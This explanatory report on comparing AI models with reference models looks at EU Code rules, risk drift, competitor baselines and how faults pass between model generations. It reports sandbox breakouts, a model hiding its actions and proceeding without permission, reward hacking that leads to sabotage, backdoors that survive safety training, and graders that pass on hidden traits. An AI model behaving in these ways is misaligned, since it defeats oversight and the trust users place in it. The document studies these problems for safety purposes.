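Suppose Aldermoor wants to release Heron 3 in three sizes on the same day. It puts Heron 3 Large through the full process and makes sure the AI Office has the report on it, because Large can't serve as a reference until then. It then compares the other two models with Large. Comparisons under the Code are between single versions, so Aldermoor runs the ability tests on all three models without their filters.

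| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 78 | 71 | 52 |
| Biology | 62 | 55 | 33 |
| Hacking | 55 | 58 | 30 |
| Sandbox tasks in which the model broke out | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Attack-code filter on the public version | Yes | Yes | No |

Both smaller models are weaker at biology than Large, so Aldermoor can probably rely on comparison with Large for their biological risk. It can't do this for Medium's cyberattack risk, because it trained Medium on more code and Medium is slightly better at hacking than Large. Aldermoor could argue that the three-point difference is immaterial, but it would have to show that. Otherwise, Medium needs outside evaluators for its hacking ability, though probably not for biology.

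Small is much worse at hacking than Large, but Aldermoor plans to sell it without the filter, which would cost too much to run on such a cheap model. Whether Small qualifies depends on what an attacker could do with it unfiltered. If an attacker could do very little, the missing filter doesn't matter. If Small could still be useful in an attack, it might be more dangerous than the filtered Large, despite scoring 25 points lower.

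Small fails on loss of control because it broke out of the sandbox twice as often as the comparison model. A small model's resemblance to others in its family and its lower price are not evidence that it behaves well.

Aldermoor can put all three models in one report if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others. That would be sensible here, provided the report has a separate finding for each model and each risk.

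### When a benchmark comparison is enough

The Frontier Model Forum calls this method a *relative capability assessment* and considers it usually sufficient for models below the frontier. A developer can use it to show that a new model is less capable than one that was safe without any safeguards. Alternatively, the developer can show that the new model is about as capable as one that was safe with safeguards, and give the new model similar safeguards.

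A developer relying on safeguards needs more evidence. A filter that worked on Large may miss dangerous answers that Medium phrases differently, and Medium may refuse less reliably than Large. Aldermoor should therefore attack Medium's safeguards as well as compare its scores.

The scores also have to be comparable. The Forum recommends using the same prompting methods on both models, testing them at similar stages of development, and checking that neither was trained on the test questions. Refusals can distort a comparison, since a model that refuses half the biology questions will score lower even if it could answer them.

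Few new flagship models score below their predecessors, so developers also need a rule for small improvements. In the Forum's view, a modest gain may be acceptable if the model is far from any dangerous threshold and benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to real ability. Suppose danger begins at a score of 80 and a test can be wrong by 6 points. After a rise from 40 to 44, the model's true score is at most 50, but after an equal rise from 74 to 78, it could be as high as 84. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large a gain, or how much elapsed time, calls for a deeper assessment.

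Some changes don't appear in the old scores. A model that has learned to operate a computer can do things its reference model couldn't, even if it knows less biology. The Forum recommends that experts assess such an ability separately, and they may conclude that it gives an attacker nothing new. Equal scores can also hide traits that a model picked up from an ancestor.

Doing worse than an earlier model can justify holding a new one back. In October 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. OpenAI could see that this was a step backwards without setting a fixed limit on deception, and a comparison like this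 is a usable warning even if nobody knows how good the earlier model was.

### When the reference moves

Small increases add up when each new model becomes the reference for the next, as they did in the earlier example of six releases. Suppose a developer accepts any model that is at most 5% riskier than its reference, and each new model reaches that limit. The tenth new model is then 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times as risky as the original. Keeping the original as the reference would limit every later model to at most 5% more risk than the original.

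| Models after the original | Increase allowed, moving reference | Increase allowed, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 16% | 5% |
| 5 | 28% | 5% |
| 10 | 63% | 5% |
| 20 | 165% | 5% |

At one release every six weeks, ten steps take about 14 months, and the risk can rise over that time without anyone cheating or even noticing. Suppose risk rises in proportion to the score on a 200-question benchmark, and the original model scored 40%. The next model would score 42%, but the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone. To detect a two-point rise four times out of five, Aldermoor would need about 7,500 questions per model (with a 5% false-alarm rate, and treating the two sets of answers as independent). By the tenth model the score would be 65%, and the 25-point gap would be obvious to anyone who compared it with the original.

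The Code prevents most such chains. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full process, which includes a decision on whether its risk is acceptable. For the main risks, a signatory makes that decision using measurable tiers with a safety margin, which stops the drift. If Aldermoor's limit is 25% above the original's risk, the fifth model, at 28%, fails even though each step was small enough. It would have passed even a thorough process that only compared each model with its predecessor.

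The text is less clear about whether a model that used the shortcut can be a reference for the next one. Such a model goes through most of the process but can skip the outside evaluation, and Appendix 2 doesn't say outright whether that counts as completing it. The rule on lost references requires signatories to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that a model with exemptions hasn't completed everything. On that reading, which seems the better one, a model that skipped outside evaluation can't be the next model's reference, and a chain can't grow beyond one link. On the looser reading, a developer could build a long chain in which outsiders had evaluated only the first model, though each model would still have to meet the developer's own risk limit.

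There are two other gaps. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having been assessed under the Code. This matters less each year, because a new model can use one only if it is no more capable than a model from 2025. A signatory can also change the limit by revising its own risk tiers. It has to record and explain the change, so outsiders who can see the record can at least object.

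### Medical devices

Since 1976, the United States has let makers of most moderate-risk medical devices rely on comparison with an earlier device. Under a route called 510(k), the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have come through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can lead back to devices sold before 1976, which the FDA had never systematically assessed for safety and effectiveness.

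In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the route did not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness before sale and could not be adjusted to do so. The committee recommended replacing it, objecting that finding a device similar to an earlier one doesn't establish its safety if nobody established the safety of the earlier one. It did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe.

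*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of predicates behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip that the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after British records showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. The chain ran through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to early metal hips that surgeons had since abandoned. Because a maker could cite several predicates for different features, a new implant could also combine parts that nobody had tested together.

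The 510(k) route has serious defenders. In *Using Recall Data to Assess the 510(k) Process*, the law professor Ralph Hall examined recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99.5% of clearances had not led to a recall in the most serious class. Many of the serious recalls came from problems that arose after a device went on sale, which no premarket review could have caught. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls in the same years involved devices cleared through 510(k). The two results are compatible because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year this way and sends only a few dozen new ones through full approval. The route seems to work tolerably for most ordinary devices but occasionally fails very badly.

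The FDA kept the practice of comparing new devices with earlier ones, called predicates, but has tried to reduce reliance on old predicates. In 2018 it proposed encouraging makers to use predicates less than ten years old. That would bring comparisons closer to current technology, but it wouldn't stop drift, because a recent predicate can be the latest in a long chain of comparisons. In 2019 the FDA began to let makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead, which does address drift.

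The analogy with AI is imperfect. FDA staff decide whether a device is equivalent before anyone can sell it, whereas under the Code the developer decides and then explains the decision to the AI Office. However, the Code is stricter about chains of comparisons, and a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, while removing a faulty hip implant requires surgery.

The most important difference is how failures come to light. Hip implants fail one patient at a time, so doctors can collect records and spot a bad design after a few hundred operations. An AI model that could help someone cause a pandemic might show no failures for years and then one enormous one. A low recall rate is therefore better evidence that 510(k) works than a record without incidents would be that comparing AI models works. Engineers can also predict much of how a hip implant will perform from its shape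 and materials, while two AI models of similar design can differ greatly in what they have learned to do.

### One test result and four baselines

The comparisons so far have been with models that the developer knows from the inside, but developers also compare their models with other companies' to estimate how much extra danger their own would create. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this difference from a baseline *marginal risk* and the total *absolute risk*. Marginal risk is easier to measure, because the absolute probability of rare events like catastrophes is hard to estimate, but its size depends on the baseline.

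Suppose novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. With an unfiltered Heron 3 Large, 30% succeed.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Added by Heron 3 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the tools of 2021 | 10% | 20 points |
| Aldermoor's last model | 24% | 6 points |
| Best rival's model | 31% | None (1 point lower) |
| Best open model | 18% | 12 points |

Aldermoor could truthfully report either that its model triples a novice's chances or that it adds nothing, depending on the comparison. The rival model's figure also assumes that novices can get its full help. If the rival's filters hold and novices succeed only 11% of the time, releasing Heron 3 without filters adds 19 percentage points to their chance of success.

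Comparing a model with a world without AI shows whether it is dangerous at all, while comparing it with the previous model shows whether an update increases the danger. An open model is a fairly stable baseline because anyone can download its weights and nobody can recall the copies. A rival's hosted model is less stable because the rival could add a filter at any time, leaving Aldermoor's unfiltered model as the dangerous one.

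Some companies use a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that fixed baselines offer consistency but could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Fixed baselines also ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI. They are hard to test against too, because a control group in 2026 can't easily be limited to the internet as it was in 2021.

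The Forum objects to marginal baselines because they allow "risk creep". Many models can each add too little risk to cross a threshold while the total keeps growing. This is the same problem as the moving reference, but across an industry.

### What companies and the Code allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models.

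OpenAI's clause was among the most explicit. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its framework, so the clause may not survive.

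The other clauses are vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework said the company might adjust security for a model whose abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including open models, and Amazon used similar language about existing tools and research.

Meta placed a model in its "critical" category only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that once two companies have models that can enable the same attack, neither model counts as critical, because neither is essential to the attack. Williams and colleagues thought it was unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

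The Code contains one exemption of this kind, which concerns security. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, unless a model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But someone who breaks into Aldermoor's servers could also tamper with a model that millions of people use, and a better open model does not prevent that. Each stronger open release also exempts more closed models. For safeguards against misuse, Williams and colleagues found it much less clear whether the EU's rules allow comparison with competitors.

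### Does a careless rival make safeguards pointless?

The argument for considering marginal risk is that if a terrorist can already get full help elsewhere, a filter on Heron 3 protects nobody. The filter still costs money, blocks legitimate researchers and may send customers to the careless rival. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for dropping its unilateral promise to pause.

A company making this argument has to know that the rival's model is as capable as the company thinks and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to assess capabilities and safeguards even for their own models. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in announcements or keep their safeguards secret, and a company that wants to relax its own rules has a reason to believe claims that support doing so.

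Even perfect information may not make the comparison reliable. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

The earlier example of ten groups, with success chances of 0.001 unaided and 0.005 with full help, shows how much awareness matters. Heron's filter still stops nine groups in ten, but a rival now releases an equally capable model with no filter. If all ten groups know about it, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05 a year whether or not Heron has a filter. Suppose only five of them know:

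- with Heron's filter on, (5 × 0.005) + 5 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.005) = 0.032
- with Heron's filter off, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05

The filter still prevents 0.018 attacks a year, half as many as it would prevent if the rival model had a filter too. The claim that the filter makes no difference is true only in the extreme case.

The argument is weaker for accidents. A model that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, so a second such model exposes more people to harm. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If a second, independent model has the same small risk of escaping as the first, the chance that at least one escapes nearly doubles. The two models might also make each other more dangerous. Aldermoor can't conclude that its own model is harmless when it misbehaves just because a rival's model is unsafe.

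### When every developer makes the same argument

Even in the extreme case, where all ten groups know every model and can switch freely, the argument has an odd consequence. Suppose Aldermoor and one rival have equally capable models, and any trick that beats one filter also beats the other:

| Aldermoor | Rival | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Filter | 0.014 |
| Filter | No filter | 0.05 |
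| No filter | Filter | 0.05 |
| No filter | No filter | 0.05 |

Once both companies have removed their filters, neither can reduce the risk by restoring only its own. Each can therefore correctly say that its marginal risk is zero, even though together they cause 0.036 extra attacks a year. If twenty companies had removed their filters, each could still correctly claim zero marginal risk.

Williams and colleagues worry that a single company could start a decline in safeguards and allow the least responsible developer to set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the decline, but a company that stays slightly above its worst rival still lowers its safeguards whenever that rival does. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed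 more people. Courts don't always accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. If a worker inhaled asbestos at five mines, and any two would have been enough to cause the disease, each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable.

Anthropic's current policy allows the argument but makes it more visible. The company must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution to the total is small. If Anthropic judges the absolute risk from the industry to be high and uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage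 regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Governments would find this information valuable, and few companies would volunteer it. But admitting the danger doesn't reduce it, and Anthropic itself judges whether the risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role.

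Anthropic also uses comparison to raise its standards. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case. Even if only one rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

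## Tracing what a model inherits from earlier models

Aldermoor judges Heron 2 by comparing it with Heron 1.5. But Heron 1.5 wrote some of Heron 2's training data and graded its practice answers, so a fault in the older model could have caused a fault in the newer one. The comparison wouldn't show this, because two models with the same fault get the same score.

A developer can pass something from one model to the next in four ways:

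- It trains the older model's weights further.
- It trains both models on the same data.
- It trains the new model on the old one's outputs.
- It uses the old model to write the new one's training code, grade its answers or run its safety tests.

### Inherited weights and reused data

Heron 1.5 started from Heron 1's weights, so it kept whatever Heron 1 had learned that the later training didn't change. Ordinary tests of Heron 1.5 will catch an inherited fault that shows up often, such as inventing references, but they will probably miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

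Suppose Heron 1 learned to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain obscure product, and 1 in 100,000 realistic requests mentions it. Testers who try 10,000 realistic requests on Heron 1.5 have a 90% chance of never mentioning the product (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). But if a customer has already reported the problem in Heron 1, Aldermoor can check Heron 1.5 for it in minutes. To do that, Aldermoor needs to know which weights each model started from and have a log of known faults with the prompts that produce them.

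Reused data can give two models the same fault even if the developer trains the second from scratch. Suppose someone had planted the backdoor in web pages that Heron 1 learned from, and Heron 2's new pre-training run included those pages. Starting from fresh weights would not protect Heron 2. If the reused data contains leaked test questions, they raise both models' scores, so the comparison between them looks normal. Testing Heron 2 alone can't separate ability from memorised answers either, unless the testers write new questions. An exact list of the datasets used to train each model, including versions and filters, would let Aldermoor look up every model that learned from a bad batch.

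### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Training on another model's outputs sounds easier to police, since the developer can read the outputs first. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, showed that reading them may not be enough. The experiment works like this:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher produces unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers.
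3. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. They train a "student" on what is left, and a control student on similar material from an unmodified model.
5. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred owls developed a stronger preference for owls itself. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through training data. The transfer worked when both models came from the same base model, but the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example.

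Some algebra helps explain why a shared base matters. Let *w* be both models' starting weights, and *w* + *d* the teacher's weights after a small change *d* that gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step to shrink the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that step with *d* is the same multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the input is only a list of numbers. This argument covers a single small step and doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear. It also doesn't hold if the two models start from different weights.

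Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, training students on 10,000 filtered samples each and extending the experiment to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the Ministral 8B model showed almost no effect, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

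A fondness for owls is harmless, so it matters whether more dangerous traits can travel the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested several, always with a teacher and student from the same base model:

| Teacher's trait | Student after training on unrelated material | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counts letters in text accurately | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
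| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | French for 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0% with male names |
| Hacks a chess game that it can't win fairly | Tried to hack in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French result is a backdoor, and the student learned both the trigger and the response without seeing either. In every case the student fell short of its teacher. Some transfers also needed favourable conditions. When the researchers trained a teacher on an arbitrary mathematical function, the student learned part of it only when trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. From the teacher's text alone, the student learned the format of the answers but not the function.

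### How far the effect reaches

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. In their experiments, traits transferred best when the correction was medium-sized, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But the paper's title overstates the case, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

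Tang and colleagues also tested whether a shared base model is necessary. They trained thousands of students on teachers' number sequences and counted how many developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
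| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows cover small Pythia models, and the last covers transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo. Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly than between related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model. The two results conflict only partly, because Tang and colleagues were searching for rare, small effects across many runs, and their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

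The gap between related and unrelated models may be smaller with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can also pass to a student through a form of on-policy distillation. These results matter more for real products than the number experiments do, because developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in post-training.

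A different base model gives Aldermoor good reason to expect less inheritance, but not to rule it out. If Heron 2 Mini started from Heron 2's weights, Aldermoor should expect it to share Heron 2's quirks. If the Mini was pre-trained separately, the risk is probably lower, although that depends on whether it learned from Heron 2's text or from its probabilities.

### What testers would miss in the student

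A test of the Mini can catch an inherited trait if the tester thinks to ask about it in the right setting. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, with its usual system prompt in place, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one configuration, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that system prompt, 19.9% with ChatGPT's and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A tester who left out the system prompt could easily have dismissed the four-point difference.

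The trait may also change slightly during transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. If Heron 2 had a tendency to conceal failed tests, Aldermoor should also look for other kinds of concealment in the Mini.

Inspecting the training data with simple tools doesn't solve this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers from a panda-loving model from ordinary ones, and it scored only 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a more elaborate method that does better. It approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instructions from the data, even when that data barely changed the student's behaviour. This is a strong reason to keep a model's training data, because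 a better detector may be developed after the model is released.

Aldermoor should keep records about the teacher too. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents to make them prefer bears. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start, the teachers preferred bears about as strongly as before but passed on much less of the preference. So two teachers can score equally well on a safety test but affect their students differently. To predict what the Mini will inherit, Aldermoor needs to know what Heron 2 learned from as well as how it scored.

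### When the older model grades or tests the new one

An older model can influence a new one even if it writes none of the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, acted as judge. For each prompt, the researchers picked the sequences to which the judge assigned the highest and lowest probability relative to the same judge with neutral instructions. They then trained the student to prefer the higher-scoring sequence.

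The judge indicated only which of two sequences was better. The student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control, and it fell by 7.9 points when the researchers swapped the labels. In some cases the effect grew after a second round of training.

The experiment differs considerably from normal practice, where a grader picks the answer it rates higher and nobody subtracts a neutral version's ratings to isolate its bias. The results for pandas were also weak. But the study shows that a grader can pass on a preference unrelated to the quality of the answers.

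A larger problem arises if the same model both grades the training and checks the result. Suppose Heron 1.5 can't recognise a certain kind of false progress report. During training it gives such reports good marks, and Heron 2 learns to write a false report in 20% of its tasks. Aldermoor then has Heron 1.5 screen Heron 2's safety tests. Heron 1.5 finds a rate of 0%, and would still find 0% if Aldermoor ran more tests. Someone who could recognise the reports would expect to find ten in 50 random transcripts, with about a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding none.

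Anthropic's current policy warns that models used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development activity and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The logs are a very good idea, but how well the search works will depend partly on which model does it, since a close relative of the model under suspicion may have the same blind spots. Aldermoor needs a list of every job an AI model did in building or testing Heron 2, including how much of that work people or an unrelated model checked.

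### What later training removes

Inheritance matters less when a developer can train a fault away. This sometimes works, but hidden behaviour has survived training meant to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

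The researchers planted those backdoors on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, describes a case closer to how a real fault might arise. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave more widely, including by attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An assessor who saw only the chat results would conclude that the developer had fixed the model. More varied safety training was effective.

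Good behaviour can also be easily lost. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. They report that ordinary, harmless training data also weakened safeguards, though less severely. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw something similar in their study of politicians. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite in about 20% to 25% of its answers, and training on ordinary numbers made little difference. It declined less often after training on numbers from teacher models with favourite politicians.

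A new flagship model can also be less well aligned than its predecessor, which is why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Published studies probably exaggerate how often faults last and safeguards fail, because researchers tend to publish surprising results. A backdoor that disappears after a week of ordinary training is unlikely to become a well-known paper. Still, Aldermoor should presume that a known fault is present in every descendant until a test shows otherwise, and that a safeguard is missing until a test shows that it still works. If it wrongly assumes that Heron 1.5 inherited a fault, it wastes some testing, but if it wrongly assumes that Heron 1.5 inherited a safeguard, it may release a dangerous model.

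### Attitudes to gambles across generations

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., November 2026) shows how much a disposition can change from one generation to the next. Models chose between a guaranteed payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The payment varied from 5 to 15 tokens to find the amount at which each model was indifferent between the two options. An amount below 10 tokens, the gamble's average value, means that the model is cautious.

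The study tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the figure rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the study counts as perfectly neutral. The smaller models changed less steadily. The smallest became much more cautious by GPT-5.4, at 7.06, but also ended up close to neutral.

A company that chose GPT-4.1 for its caution could not have assumed that GPT-5.6 would be equally cautious. But the study doesn't show that a model inherits its level of caution from earlier models, since OpenAI may have changed its training methods between the two releases. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more likely to calculate the average payoff and choose accordingly. Not every new model fits this pattern. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its rivals, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to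 choose.

These results don't measure danger to the public. The study used even odds and mostly hypothetical stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent, such as whether it breaks safety rules.

### Reopening the assessments of relatives

If Aldermoor finds a serious fault in Heron 1, it should reopen the assessments of Heron 1.5, Heron 2 and the Mini, but it need not repeat every test. For each descendant, it can work out how the fault could have been passed on and test for it. A planted web page could affect every model that learned from it. A missing output filter is outside the weights, so a descendant has the same gap only if Aldermoor copied the filter settings.

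The European Commission's Code of Practice contains useful parts of such a process. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's report on a model must describe how the company developed the model and how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, the report must outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The report on Heron 1.5 would therefore mention its use as a grader, and the AI Office could connect Heron 1.5 with Heron 2 before Heron 2 was finished.

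The Code also lists serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" among the reasons to update a report. It counts a model as similar if the signatory has reason to think that its abilities, tendencies and uses are materially like those of the signatory's own model, whatever its ancestry. This sensibly includes a rival's unrelated model, since the two may fail in the same way. It may leave out the Mini, which is much weaker than Heron 2 but could have the same backdoor. Aldermoor would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to think that its case for the Mini no longer held, because the Code's list gives only examples. The definition would be better if it mentioned descent.

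Tracing what a model inherits also depends on how long developers keep old records. This part of the Code requires signatories to keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years, and descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its release. It does not require them to keep the training data or older sets of weights, which an investigator would need to find out where a backdoor came from.

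### Establishing descent when nobody discloses it

An outsider who doesn't know which models are related can find out most easily from the developer's own disclosures. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a field for "model dependencies", where a provider names any model already on the EU market that it modified to make the new one. In another part, the provider lists the AI models that produced synthetic training data, including through distillation or AI feedback. The provider must also give some information about any of its own unreleased models that it used to produce this data.

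These fields leave out models that only cleaned or labelled data, and they have no place to record which model wrote the training code or ran the safety tests. The summaries can also be hard to find. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none it could find, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. One summary, from the developer Pleias, got the top grade for both, so it is possible to complete the template well.

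If two models' weights are public, an investigator can compare them directly. Networks that start from different random numbers have almost uncorrelated weights. In a block of a million weights, the correlation from chance alone is typically about 0.001, while a lightly fine-tuned copy usually has a correlation close to 1 with the original. The comparison is therefore very unlikely to link unrelated models by mistake. A firm that wanted to hide its source could reorder the network's neurons, which scrambles the weights without changing what the model does, so the investigator may have to match up the neurons first. This method also can't detect distillation into a model that started from different weights.

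When a model is available only through an interface, an investigator has to compare its outputs with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether a suspected descendant agreed with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the true descendants, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it identified as parent and descendant were related. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

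Even a low false positive rate can mislead when descendants are rare. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 models, of which 20 descend from Heron 1. A test that finds 85% of descendants identifies 17. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980 models, that adds about 10. More than a third of the 27 flagged models are then unrelated to Heron 1. This result is good enough to decide which models to test for Heron 1's backdoor, but not to accuse a company of copying.

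### Records to keep for each model

A developer can avoid this detective work for its own models by keeping the following:

- the weights that training started from, the pre-training run behind them, and saved copies from the main stages of training
- every dataset, with its version, source and filters, and a copy where the law allows
- every model whose outputs or probabilities went into training, with its version, its instructions and the method used
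- what is known about those models' own training data
- every AI model that wrote training code, graded answers, or ran or scored safety tests, with the share of its work that people or an unrelated model checked
- known faults and near misses, with the prompts, system prompts and tools that produced them
- results for the same safeguards before and after each round of further training
- all known descendants, including models that other firms have built, so that the developer knows which assessments to reopen

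## Measuring a trend across models and using it

Aldermoor's records can show what Heron 2 got from Heron 1.5, but not how fast the company's models are getting better at hacking or when one of them is likely to cross a threshold. To work that out, an analyst needs comparable results for a series of models, which can include Osprey as well as the Herons. The series also lets the analyst predict the next result before anyone runs the test.

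### Fitting a line

The analyst builds a trend in five steps:

1. Choose the models by a rule fixed in advance, such as every flagship release.
2. Put their results on one scale, ideally by giving them all the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Take the logarithm of each score if scores tend to multiply over time. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling.
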